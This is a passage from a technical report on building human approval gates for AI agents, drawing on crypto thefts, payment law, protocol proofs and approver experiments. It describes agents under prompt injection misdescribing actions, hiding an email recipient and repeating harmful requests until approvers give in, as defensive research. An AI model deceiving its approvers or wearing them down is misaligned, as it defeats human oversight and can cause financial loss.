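In April 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Drift Protocol lost about $285 million after attackers used approvals they had collected in advance. No AI agent was involved, but the approval step resembled the one for the supplier payment. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could approve an administrative change, which then took effect immediately.

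On Solana, the blockchain that Drift runs on, a signed transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds. The attackers used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until someone advances the nonce. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs what happened from blockchain records and Drift's own timeline:

- By March 23, at least two council members had signed transactions that used durable nonces.
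- On March 27, Drift changed the council's membership, which made those signatures useless.
- By March 30, the attackers again had the two signatures they needed, this time from the new council.
- On April 1, they submitted the signed transactions and took administrative control. They then drained the money in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

Fortune (2026) reported that the council had approved the transactions weeks before they ran. According to BlockSec's timeline, the approvals used to run them were at most five days old, because the membership change had cancelled the earlier ones. A one-week expiry would therefore not have stopped the transactions.

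Accounts differ on how the attackers got the signatures. BlockSec, writing two days after the theft, blamed phishing or misleading requests. *Drift Protocol*, a later report by the cryptocurrency cover provider Nexus Mutual, describes malware on at least two contributors' devices. *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that two members unwittingly signed away control after social engineering. In all three accounts, the attackers had the signatures before they needed them and chose when to use them.

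Each signed transaction ran only once, as the durable nonce was meant to ensure, and the signatures matched the transactions that ran. Single use and a matching digest therefore don't make up for a missing time limit. A limit of a few minutes might not have stopped the theft, because attackers who could get two signatures close together could have acted at once. But it would have prevented them from holding the signatures until a good moment, and it might have forced them to start again after any hitch.

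Drift signers who changed their minds couldn't withdraw a signature unless whoever controlled the nonce advanced it, so an approver should be able to cancel directly with the gate until the payment goes out. Drift's membership change cancelled the old signatures, and a gate should likewise cancel every open approval when the list of approvers changes. At Drift, the cancellation only delayed the attackers by a few days, and BlockSec suggests the membership change may even have helped them, since signers expect unusual requests during a handover. Nexus Mutual argues a delay of 24 to 48 hours on administrative changes would have given Drift time to notice. Such a delay seems the most useful protection here, because it would have worked even if the signatures were fresh.

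### The precedent in payment law

European banks have had to tie approvals to particular payments since 2019. Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, the dynamic linking rule, applies when a bank uses strong authentication for a remote electronic payment. It has four requirements:

1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
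3. The code the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and to the payee the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen throughout the process. The rule doesn't prescribe a technique, so a bank can comply without using the formula above.

The rule is a good model for an agent's actions, but it is too narrow. Emails and deletions have no amount or payee, and even for a payment, the invoice number and payment date can matter. When a payer approves a batch of payments, the article requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but the code doesn't have to cover how much each payee gets. A batch that pays $240,000 to one supplier and $8,000 to another has the same total and payees as one with the amounts reversed. A gate should therefore compute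 the digest over the complete list of payments.

The law also requires both a truthful display and a matching code. Designers of agent approvals have sometimes built only the code and left the display to whoever installs the software.

### Two recent designs for agents

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk of letting agents hold credentials. An agent with the company's bank password can pay anyone at any time, whatever the approval screen shows. The paper cites an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents. In its secret-use delegation protocol, the agent never receives the password. The agent proposes an operation, the approver signs it, and a separate program called the custodian uses the password to carry it out.

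The operation has three parts. The first describes the action, the second names who may carry it out and who may receive any secret it releases, and the third sets the expiry time and the number of uses. The approver's device signs

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where o is the operation, r is a value that the custodian issues for one use, and ‖ means joining the parts together. The value r lasts only minutes, and the custodian discards it even if a later check fails, so an attacker can't keep trying different operations with the same r.

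Unlike an ordinary gate, SUDP uses the approval to unlock the password itself. The custodian stores the password encrypted, and the approver's device supplies a key needed to decrypt it, so someone who steals the custodian's storage gets nothing usable. Yu and colleagues give proofs for six of their seven security properties. The seventh, protecting the password from an attacker who reads the custodian's memory while the password is in use, requires special hardware.

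The protocol would need some changes to handle the supplier payment. Any one registered device can unlock the stored secrets, so the custodian would have to enforce the two-approver rule in software. The one-day delay is also awkward, because the custodian would have to either hold the unlocking key overnight or ask for it again.

Microsoft's design is closer to a conventional gate. It is part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces policy on agents while they run (Siddique, 2026). Microsoft accepted the design on June 11, 2026, as decision record 0030. According to Kodathala and colleagues, it computes a digest over the whole action, accepts each approval only once, refuses the action if any check fails, and keeps a log in which each entry contains a digest of the previous one. A language model's output can't count as a person's approval.

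The software rejected every change Kodathala and colleagues made after approval, and they called it the strongest outside design they examined, but they found two limitations. Three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. The mismatch would block a valid approval rather than allow an invalid one, and storing amounts as text, as in the record above, avoids it. The software also accepted 50 open requests, because Microsoft leaves volume limits to whoever runs it.

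| | SUDP | Microsoft's design | Kodathala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest covers the whole action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approver's device signs it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approver's device unlocks the credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Screen built from the action record | Required, but left to the implementer | Left to the implementer | Included |
| Evidence | Written proofs | Outside tests of the software | Machine-checked proofs and simulations |

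The second row matters most to an auditor. Without the approver's signature, the company's evidence that the finance manager approved the payment is an entry in the gate's log, so the auditor has to trust whoever runs the gate. Anyone with the finance manager's public key can check her signature. Microsoft's approach may be enough for a company that controls its own gate and only wants to stop the agent from swapping payments. But a company needs the signature if it might later have to prove to a bank or a court who approved what.

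Such evidence has no settled format yet. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes one in which a person's device signs the exact action after checking that the person is present. Outsiders could then verify the receipt without relying on the agent or its operator.

### What the proofs assume

Needham and Schroeder's protocol has only three essential messages, yet its flaw went unnoticed for 17 years, so careful reading is a weak safeguard. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, found the attack with a program that searches through a protocol's possible runs. The program found no attack on the repaired version in a small system, and Lowe then proved that this result holds for a system of any size.

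Kodathala and colleagues did something similar with a newer program, Tamarin. They wrote 53 lemmas, which are precise statements that the program tries to prove or refute. The attacker in their model controls the agent, chooses every action, sees every signature and can send the gate any message, over any number of sessions. All 53 lemmas came out as expected. Some were expected to be false, because they described weaker designs in which the program was supposed to find an attack.

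For the full design, Tamarin proved that an action runs only if the approver approved it beforehand, that each approval can be used at most once, and that a valid signature could only have come from the approver's device. In a weaker design where the approval didn't name the action, each approval could still be used only once, but it was no longer tied to a specific action. Removing the step that marks approvals as used broke only the single-use property. When the gate and the approver shared one secret key, the only property lost was the ability to prove to outsiders that the approver had produced the approval, since the gate could have produced it too.

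The proofs depend on three assumptions about the world outside the protocol. Kodathala and colleagues removed each in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

| Assumption | What fails without it | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The approver decides from the action record and not from the agent's account | She can approve one action while believing it is another | Her device signed the action that runs |
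| Only the approver can register the first key in her name | The agent can approve its own actions as if it were her | Each approval runs at most once |
| The page on her phone shows the same action that it passes on for signing | She can see one action and sign another | The signature still proves which action her device signed |

The model also assumes that the gate is honest, that no two records share a digest and that each record has only one standard encoding. It leaves out expiry times because a fresh approval number already prevents reuse. In the model, an approval from last month is as valid as one from this morning, so the proofs would not have revealed the problem at Drift.

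A company can satisfy the second assumption by registering every approver's key before the agent starts work and delivering the registration code in person or by some other route the agent can't reach. The other two assumptions are harder to satisfy because they depend on what the approver's screen shows and whether she reads it.

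## Showing the approver the action itself

The finance manager's phone can sign the correct digest while showing her a different payment. A passkey doesn't prevent this. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the device holding the passkey signs the challenge but doesn't display it, so the manager sees only what the approval page shows her.

### What you see is what you sign

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* describes this as the ability to show that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that she can sign it only if nobody has tampered with it.

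Taken literally, the phrase asks for something impossible. A signer never sees the string of bits that she signs, only one of many possible presentations of it, according to Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. They therefore define the requirement as a relation between two presentations:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here F_S is everything that turns the document into what the signer sees, F_V does the same for someone who verifies the signature, and ≡ means the two results have the same meaning. The relation must hold for every verifier, on any system, at any later time. The two presentations can look different. A grainy fax of an order still counts if the recipient can tell that it is complete and unambiguous.

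For the supplier payment, the document is the action record, F_S is the manager's approval screen and F_V is the auditor's. If both screens show the payment date as 08/12/2026, a British manager will read December 8 and an American auditor will read August 12. The digest matches, but the manager and auditor disagree about which date she approved. The company can avoid this by spelling out months and time zones. It should also store the version of the display software with each approval, so that an auditor can reproduce the manager's screen years later.

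None of this helps if an attacker controls the manager's screen. The manager therefore needs a trusted display, a screen whose contents come from the action record through software the agent cannot alter.

### What Bybit's signers saw

On February 21, 2025, North Korea's Lazarus Group stole about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. No AI agent was involved, but the theft shows what can happen when approvers' keys are secure but their display is false.

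Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain that required at least three signatures to act. The signers reviewed transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet} and signed them with their own keys. Curvegrid (2025) reports that the transaction that enabled the theft had valid signatures from three of the six signers.

The attackers first targeted Safe, the company behind the website. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they broke into a developer's laptop on February 4 and hijacked login sessions to get past multi-factor authentication. They changed the website's code on February 19, according to Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025). The new code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. Bybit announced that investigators found no sign of a break-in at the exchange itself, so an audit limited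 to its own systems would probably have missed the problem.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) uses the altered code to show how the displayed transaction differed from the signed one.

| | On the website | In the signed transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent purpose | Routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets | Call to a program that the attackers had written |
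| Amount | The intended sum | Zero |
| Type of operation | Ordinary call | "Delegatecall", which lets another program's code change the wallet itself |
| Effect | Money moves to Bybit's everyday wallet | The attackers' code takes control of the wallet |

The signed transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet, which the attackers then emptied. Because the transaction itself moved no money, a limit on payment amounts would not have caught it. This is another reason to put changes of control in the top approval tier, whatever their score.

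After each signature, the altered code restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that all the signers saw the correct address displayed, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

It is less clear what the signers saw on their signing devices. Some hardware wallets, small devices that hold a private key and sign on request, could show the transaction's separate fields, but Rivas and colleagues show that the most important ones would have appeared as long hexadecimal strings. Other devices could offer only "blind signing", in which the signer approves data she can't read. One readable clue was that the operation type had changed from 0 to 1. But Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type on January 14, so even a signer who noticed the change might have approved it.

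### Why three signatures did not help

Requiring three signatures protects a company if one signer is dishonest or loses a key, but not if all the signers rely on the same false display. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all of Bybit's signers used the compromised website. A fourth or fifth signer would have seen the same false transfer.

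Software could have caught the mismatch more easily than the signers could. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server accepted the original transaction details with a signature that did not match them. Safe has since added a check that rejects such combinations. The check would not have been a complete defense, because attackers who controlled the website's code could also have changed what the page displayed. A separate service that compared each transaction with Bybit's own rules might have stopped the theft.

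The two approvers of the supplier payment should therefore not depend on the same display software. The finance manager could use the gate's approval page while the purchasing officer uses the bank's app, if the bank lets the company set up the payment there in advance. European banks already have to show payers the amount and the payee. Someone would have to falsify two unrelated displays in the same way to deceive both approvers.

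### Readable signing since the theft

Within a week, Safe committed to leading an industry-wide effort to make transactions easier to verify, according to the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025). A separate project has since produced a common standard. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) launched Clear Signing in May 2026, building on a format that the hardware wallet maker Ledger introduced in 2023.

A Clear Signing description is a file that lets a wallet turn a transaction's raw data into readable text. Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation launches Clear Signing standard to end blind signing exploits* explains that anyone can submit a description, independent reviewers can attest that it is accurate, and each wallet decides which sources to trust. Ledger reports that several of the devices it sells already show the readable text on a tamper-resistant screen.

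Whether this would have prevented the Bybit theft depends on what a wallet does when it has no description. The attackers' program was three days old, so a trusted reviewer is unlikely to have vouched for it. But the attackers had given its function the same form as an ordinary token transfer, and a wallet that relied on the form alone could have shown a harmless transfer of zero tokens. Each description must therefore apply only to a specific program, and the wallet should refuse to sign when a program has no description. For the two highest tiers, the approval gate must likewise block any action for which it can't produce a complete card.

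An accurate screen can also go out of date while the approver reads it. Faridi (2026), in *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw*, describes a flaw in some of Ledger's readable signing. While the user reviewed a transaction, a malicious application could send competing commands that affected the data to be signed. The gate can avoid this by freezing the action record before it draws the card. Any change then creates a new request and invalidates the old card.

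### Nine ways to ask for approval

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a truthful card helps when an agent lies. They built one gate and ran it in nine versions.

| Design | What the approver gets |
|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing, because policy allows the action |
| Chat confirmation | A question in the agent's own chat |
| Agent-written card | The agent's description, shown outside its chat |
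| Session approval | A passkey request that covers the whole run or session |
| One-time code | A code that does not identify the action |
| Payee and amount | A signed approval that shows only those two details |
| Trusted card on the agent's computer | The full card, without a second device or a signature |
| Trusted card on a phone | The full card, with the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted |
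| Phone card without explanation | The same card with the box removed |

No people took part. Instead, five simulated approvers stood in for different habits:

- The first compared the whole card with what the task required. Kodathala and colleagues treat it as an upper limit, since no person is that thorough.
- The second read only the most prominent details and missed changes at assumed rates, such as 20 percent for an altered name in an email address.
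- The third approved 30 percent of requests without reading them.
- The fourth became more likely to approve as the number of prompts in a session rose.
- The fifth believed the agent's text whenever it was on screen.

The main test used 609 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Each pair combines a user's task with an attacker's. The agent claimed to be carrying out the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. The table gives the fraction of attacks that succeeded.

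| | Approver who compares everything | Approver who trusts the agent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written card | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Trusted card with explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Trusted card without explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the first approver are wide but do not overlap: 0.42 to 0.65 for the agent-written card and 0.00 to 0.11 for the trusted card. The remaining 0.03 is all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page, so this approver stopped every attack that reached a trusted card.

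The second approver got no benefit from the same card until the designers removed the agent's explanation. This result follows from how they programmed the approver, so it can't be used to estimate how many real people behave that way. It does show that a trusted card can become useless if it also gives the approver something easier to read. Labeling the explanation as untrusted doesn't help an approver who ignores the label.

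Showing only the payee and the amount also has a drawback. When the agent was honest and the approver read only prominent details, 20 percent of attacks got through, compared with 6 percent with the full card. Many of the injected actions were emails, and the short display left out their subject, text or an extra recipient.

A second device produced no measurable gain. The trusted card on the agent's own computer performed the same as the phone in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted scenario and approver. The other three differed because only the phone version offered standing permissions. But the experiments did not include tampering with the computer's screen, so they could not have detected the main benefit of a phone. The attackers at Bybit tampered with what the signers saw on their computers, and a separate signing device helped little there because it lacked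 a readable display.

Repeated requests remained a problem whatever the card looked like. When the gate set no limits, an agent that made up to 30 harmful requests in a session always got one past the approver who reads prominent details. When the gate allowed one open request at a time and locked the agent out after three refusals, the agent still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of sessions. A payment gate should therefore stop an agent after the approver's first or second refusal.

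### Language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues also gave 15 current language models from nine vendors 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. For each decision, the model received the user's original request, followed by the agent's description, the trusted card, or the card without the agent's explanation. Across 6,120 decisions, the models refused 30 percent of the attacks when given only the description and 98 percent when given the card. Individual models ranged from 13 to 52 percent with the description and from 90 to 100 percent with the card.

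In one test, the agent described an email accurately but left out one recipient. All 15 models approved the email when shown this description and refused it when shown the card. Better models can't solve this by reasoning harder about the description, because it doesn't mention that recipient.

However, the models refused 16 percent of the harmless requests when shown the card, compared with none when shown the agent's description. Placeholders in the test materials caused most of these false refusals. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled the messages with text such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the card but not in the description. The models cited the placeholder in 88 of the 103 false refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2 percent. A company can expect similar refusals if its card shows an internal code where the approver expects an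 invoice.

Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The models seem to have relied on the trusted details when they had them. People may not, and these experiments can't show whether they would.

Unlike the finance manager, the models also had the user's exact request to check each detail against. A manager who has never seen the supplier's account number can read a truthful card carefully and still not know whether the number is right.

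### Displays in existing agent software

Many developers will have to build a trusted display themselves. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and pauses it for approval. Every runtime that passes on structured details leaves the display to the developer.

Two payment-related tests found that different actions could look the same to the user. The Model Context Protocol lets a server ask the user a question through a form, using text the server writes. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical requests. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the signed data identifies the merchant by a fixed number, but the sample card shows a name chosen by the merchant, so two merchants with the same name would be indistinguishable on it. The payment protocol rejected every attempt to change what the user had signed, so the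 weakness is in the sample display.

### When the action is a computer command

A payment has a few fields with familiar meanings, but the effect of a command such as `python3 deploy.py` depends on the contents of a file. The approver can see the exact command and still not know what she is approving. In the browser game described earlier, players missed more than half of the threats of this kind.

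Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the desired property "consent integrity" and gives it four conditions:

1. Software outside the agent writes the description, working from the real action.
2. The description includes every fact relevant to security, such as whether the command deletes data or sends it elsewhere.
3. The agent can't alter the display or answer the prompt.
4. Only the approved action runs.

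No program can meet the second condition for every possible command. Weng therefore sets a weaker goal. When the software can't classify something, it must label it uninspectable instead of presenting it as safe. His prototype decodes disguised commands, reads any scripts they refer to and tracks where files came from. It lets a command through without asking for approval only if it can establish that the command is harmless, relying partly on a list of trusted programs.

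Weng tested it on two public collections written by others. One contains 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary programs, and the other contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

| Result | Abusive commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompt with a specific warning | 30.5% | About 9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

The abusive commands that passed silently all used programs on the trusted list. A shorter list would catch more of them but also interrupt the user more often. Most of the ordinary commands marked uninspectable got that label only because their program wasn't on the list.

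The bottom row shows that ordinary commands were more likely than abusive ones to get the "uninspectable" label, so the label gives an approver no reason to be suspicious. The comparison is rough because the collections cover different programs, but an approver who saw this label on nearly nine out of ten ordinary commands would soon learn to ignore it. The specific warnings are more useful because they were about three times as common among the abusive commands.

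The prototype detected all 22 attacks that Weng designed himself. He advises readers to trust the 10 percent figure instead, because an earlier version had also scored perfectly on his own examples while missing common abuses. An auditor should ask who wrote the tests behind a vendor's detection rate. The prototype analyzes commands but does not control a live agent, so its results depend on the assumption that nothing can bypass it.

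For high-stakes work, sparing approvers from interpreting commands is better than explaining the commands more cleverly. A company can give the agent a tool that deletes customer records by number instead of general command-line access. The gate can then show how many records the agent would delete and from which database. If the agent needs a command line, the approver can review the resulting file changes in a staging area.

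### Whether people notice a wrong account number

People may miss a wrong detail even when the display is truthful. Suppose a bank texts a customer a one-time code and the number of the account that will receive the money, but the account is not the one she meant to pay. She would probably notice if most of the digits were different, but she could easily overlook a single changed digit. The language models tested by Kodathala and colleagues also caught plausible changes less often. With the trusted card, they refused 88 percent of attacks that visibly swapped one value for another, such as an account number with transposed digits, compared with 98 percent of all attacks.

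The bank's customer has an easier task than the finance manager because she can compare the number with the one she meant to pay. The software should compare the number with the supplier's file for the manager, since it can find a one-digit difference every time and describe it in words.

### Moving the display into the browser

In 2019, the first version of WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, included an optional extension for showing payment details on the signing device itself. A website could send a short text, which the device would show on its own screen and include in the signed data. The 2021 version dropped the extension because the major browsers had not adopted it. Many security keys also have no screen to show the text on.

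In Secure Payment Confirmation, a later standard also from the World Wide Web Consortium, the browser itself opens a window showing the payee, the amount and the card or account to be charged. If the customer agrees, her passkey signs data that includes these details, and her bank compares them with the payment it received.

This protects the customer from a shop's web page that shows one price and charges another. It offers much less protection if an attacker controls the browser or the computer, and an agent may run on the same computer as the approver's browser. It is also limited to payments and displays only a few details. For the supplier payment, it could confirm the amount but would not show the manager that the account is new.

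### A card for the supplier payment

The manager's card might look like this:

```
PAY 248,000.00 USD
to Example Components Ltd, account 4407 1182 93

WARNING: NEW ACCOUNT
This is not the account on file for this supplier.
On file:        2205 6641 70 (31 earlier payments)
Account change: NOT CONFIRMED

Bank:           EXAMPLEBANK
Pay from:       Operating account, USD
Invoice:        INV-2291, 248,000.00 USD, unpaid
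Payment time:   8 December 2026, 15:00 to 17:00 UTC
Requested by:   invoice-agent
Answer by:      7 December 2026, 15:00 UTC

[ Reject ]                         [ Approve ]

Agent's explanation (not verified): tap to open
```

The gate writes every line on this screen from the action record and company files that the agent can't edit. The first two lines show the action, the amount and the recipient, since an inattentive approver may read nothing else. If a payment had three recipients, all three would appear there.

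The warning comes next because it is the part most likely to change her decision. It shows the old account so that she can see what changed, and it makes clear that nobody has confirmed the new one. The card should not show a green tick beside the supplier's name, because she could easily take it as proof that the supplier owns the account. A card for a payment to the usual account should have no warning, or she will learn to skip warnings.

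Several other rules apply to any card. Most of them come from the design that Kodathala and colleagues tested:

- The gate writes the labels. If a tool lets the agent name a field, that name appears in a separate part of the card, where nobody could mistake it for one of the gate's own labels.
- The card makes every character visible, including those that normally leave no mark on a screen. It shortens very long values, with a clear notice and a way to open the rest.
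- Two different action records never produce the same card. The company can test this automatically by changing one field at a time.
- The card doesn't change while it is on screen.
- The gate stores the finished card along with the signed record, because the warnings come from company files and the record alone would not show that the manager received them.

The agent's explanation stays hidden until the manager opens it with one tap. The language models did no better without the explanation, but the simulated approver who trusted the agent was deceived about half the time when it was visible. The manager can get the context she needs from the invoice, which the gate should take from the accounting system, not from the agent. Whether the supplier really changed banks is a separate question that she should not have to answer from this screen.

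## Reaching the approver through a second channel

An accurate card still has to reach the finance manager, and her answer has to get back to the gate, without passing through the agent's chat. Out-of-band confirmation means that an attacker who controls the first channel also has to take over a second one. Confirming out of band can also help with the card's warning about the new account, because someone can ask the supplier directly.

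This works only if whoever controls the first channel can't do any of these things to the second:

- **Read it.** The agent could pick up a one-time code and enter it.
- **Write to it.** The agent could forge the question or the "yes".
- **Choose it.** An attacker who supplies the phone number for a check also decides who answers.

### Listing the channels an agent can reach

A designer can check for this before the agent starts work:

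1. List every channel that will carry an approval request, an answer or a check on the facts.
2. For each one, work out whether the agent could read, write to or choose it with any tool, account or stored password it can get at. Its instructions don't matter here, only its access.
3. Find out how people regain access to each channel. If the approval app emails a link to anyone setting up a new phone, an agent that reads the mailbox can take over the app too.
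4. Count all the channels the agent can reach as a single channel.
5. Repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool.

For an office agent, the answers might look like this:

| Channel | Can the agent read it? | Can it write to it? | Can it choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chat | Yes, if it belongs to the conversation | Yes | Yes, if it can start conversations |
| Email | Yes, if it has access to the mailbox | Yes, perhaps under the manager's name | Yes, if it supplies the address |
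| Text message | Yes, if her phone copies messages to a computer the agent uses | Yes, if it has a messaging tool | Yes, if it can edit her number in the company directory |
| Phone call | Yes, if it records or transcribes calls | Yes, if it has a voice tool | Yes, if it supplies the number or can redirect calls |
| App on a separate phone | No, unless the phone's screen or notifications also appear on the computer | No, unless it can control the phone or register another one | No, if the gate keeps the list of phones |

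An assistant that manages someone's mail, calendar and messages could control the first three rows and part of the fourth. It could email the manager about a payment, add a meeting about it to her calendar and text her to confirm it. She would have three messages that seem to support each other but all come from the same agent.

Agents make this mistake too. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents rightly distrusted an email sent in their owner's name. They then asked whoever was using the owner's Discord account to confirm that they were the owner, though the attacker might have controlled that account too.

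### The Arup fraud

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. It mentioned a confidential transaction, and he suspected phishing. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) says he dismissed his doubts after a video call in which the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that he then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

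Police told reporters that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, says that they invited the victim to the meeting in the original email, ended the call on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. They also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff to make the story more believable, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*.

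The employee was right to be suspicious and to want more than an email. But the fraudsters chose the second channel when they invited him to the call, and they fabricated everything he saw on it, so he couldn't use the call to check whether the email was genuine.

Better login security would probably not have helped. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says none of the company's systems were compromised. The right employee made the transfers and knew how much he was sending, but he was deceived about the reason for them.

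Hong Kong police suggest asking a caller to turn their head, using the conversation to test them, or confirming a request for money by phone. The first two might have exposed a recording, but they're getting less reliable. Greig made a live deepfake of himself with free software in about 45 minutes. It wasn't very convincing, but he isn't a specialist and the tools have improved since. Private questions can also help, but a call to the real chief financial officer doesn't depend on anyone's ability to spot a fake. The Association for Financial Professionals likewise favors procedures, such as an independent call to a known number, over trying to beat fraudsters with better technology.

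### Calling the supplier back

Contact details used to verify a request should come from existing records, never from the request itself. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* gives this advice for emails that claim a supplier has changed its payment details. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) advises people to verify account changes through a second channel, but its tip omits where to get the phone number. Someone at Arup could have followed that tip and still joined the fake call.

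Fraud of this kind is common. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals use fake or hijacked email accounts to redirect payments. IC3 puts the losses at $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint.

For the $248,000 payment, the purchasing officer can make the call, since checking the supplier's account is already his part of the approval:

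1. The gate finds that the account differs from the one on file and requires a call before it will accept his approval.
2. It shows him a phone number that was in the supplier's file before the request arrived. The agent can't edit this file.
3. He dials the number himself. An incoming call doesn't count, even if the caller seems to know all about the invoice.
4. He asks for the supplier's accounts department and has them read out the account number. If he read it to them, a distracted clerk might just say yes.
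5. He types in the number he heard, and the gate compares it with the action record.
6. The gate stores the time of the call, the number he dialed and the name of the person who answered.

If the account numbers differ or nobody answers before the deadline, the gate blocks the payment. The agent must not place the call, transfer it or summarize it for him. The finance manager's card still shows "NOT CONFIRMED" because the gate sends both approval requests at the same time. This is harmless because the payment also needs the purchasing officer's approval.

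The procedure relies on the phone number in the file being genuine. A fraudster could ask the company to update the number first, which looks harmless, and send the new bank details a month later. The purchasing officer therefore needs to call the old number before changing it. If the supplier says the old number no longer works, the officer can use one from a signed contract or visit in person. A call-back also won't stop a dishonest employee at the supplier or someone who has taken over its phone line, but both kinds of fraud are much harder than forging a letter.

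### How backchannel authentication works

For the approver's own answer, designers can use an existing standard. OpenID Connect lets an application, called the client, rely on a separate identity provider to log people in. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, extend it to cases where the client contacts the provider directly and the user answers on another device. A call center could use this to check a caller's identity, for example. The extension, known as CIBA, works as follows:

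1. The client sends a request to the provider and proves its own identity. The request must identify the user in exactly one way, such as by phone number, and it can include a short text called a binding message.
2. The provider checks the request and returns a request number that expires after a set time. In the specification's example, this is 120 seconds.
3. The provider chooses a way to reach the user, typically through her phone. It confirms her identity and asks for her decision.
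4. The client gets the result by asking repeatedly, by waiting for a notice and then collecting it, or by having the provider send it.
5. If the user agreed, the client receives an access token, which it can use to act on other systems. The request number stops working.

The third step is useful for agent approvals because the provider, not the client, chooses the channel. But the client still chooses the user and writes the binding message. If the agent's own software is the client, the agent can pick its approver and write the text she reads.

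The binding message is meant to appear on both devices so that the user can tell that they belong to the same request. Fernandez and colleagues suggest a short random value, such as "W4SCT". Despite its name, the message is only a visual cue, and the core protocol doesn't tie the access token to a particular payment. If the agent shows "W4SCT" in the chat and the same code appears on the manager's phone, she can tell that both came from the same request, but not what the request will do.

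Some versions of CIBA use the message to describe the request. The Australian identity network ConnectID (2026) requires a message with every request for personal details, and the message must state the purpose of the request in readable language. This gives the user more information, but the client still supplies it. Transmit Security, which sells a login service based on CIBA, limits the message to 20 characters with no spaces. "248000USD-4407118293" just fits, which leaves no room for the supplier's name or a warning that the account is new.

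CIBA also has an optional user code, a secret that the user must give the client before it can send her a request. This prevents strangers from flooding her phone with requests. The client must not store the code, but a manager who types it into an agent's chat has to trust the agent to follow that rule.

Most of these problems go away if the gate is the client:

- The gate takes the approver's identity from its own list.
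- It sends the action record as structured data, and the approval app builds the card from that. CIBA allows extra fields, and Kodathala and colleagues point to Rich Authorization Requests, a companion standard for sending such details.
- The binding message is only a short reference code.
- The gate keeps the access token. Otherwise, the agent might be able to use it for a different payment.

### What NIST requires

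The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for out-of-band authentication in SP 800-63B-4, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The rules apply to people logging in to government systems, so a company doesn't have to follow them for its payment gate, but most are useful there too. The table summarizes the main rules from NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*.

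| NIST's rule | What it means for the supplier payment |
|---|---|
| Both channels may end on one device, but it must not leak information between them without the user's involvement. | An agent that can read the phone's screen breaks this condition. |
| Email doesn't count as an out-of-band channel. | The gate can't rely on an approval link in an email. |
| The user must transfer a secret from one channel to the other. | Tapping "approve" is not enough. |
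| The secret must be random, have at least six digits and work only once. | The gate creates a new one for each request. |
| The user must finish within 10 minutes. | The request can stay open for hours, but the 10 minutes start when the manager opens it. |
| The verifier must limit wrong answers to short secrets and should limit push notifications. | These limits add to the gate's own limit on refused requests. |
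| Codes sent over the phone network are a restricted method, and users must have an alternative. | The approval app is the normal method. |

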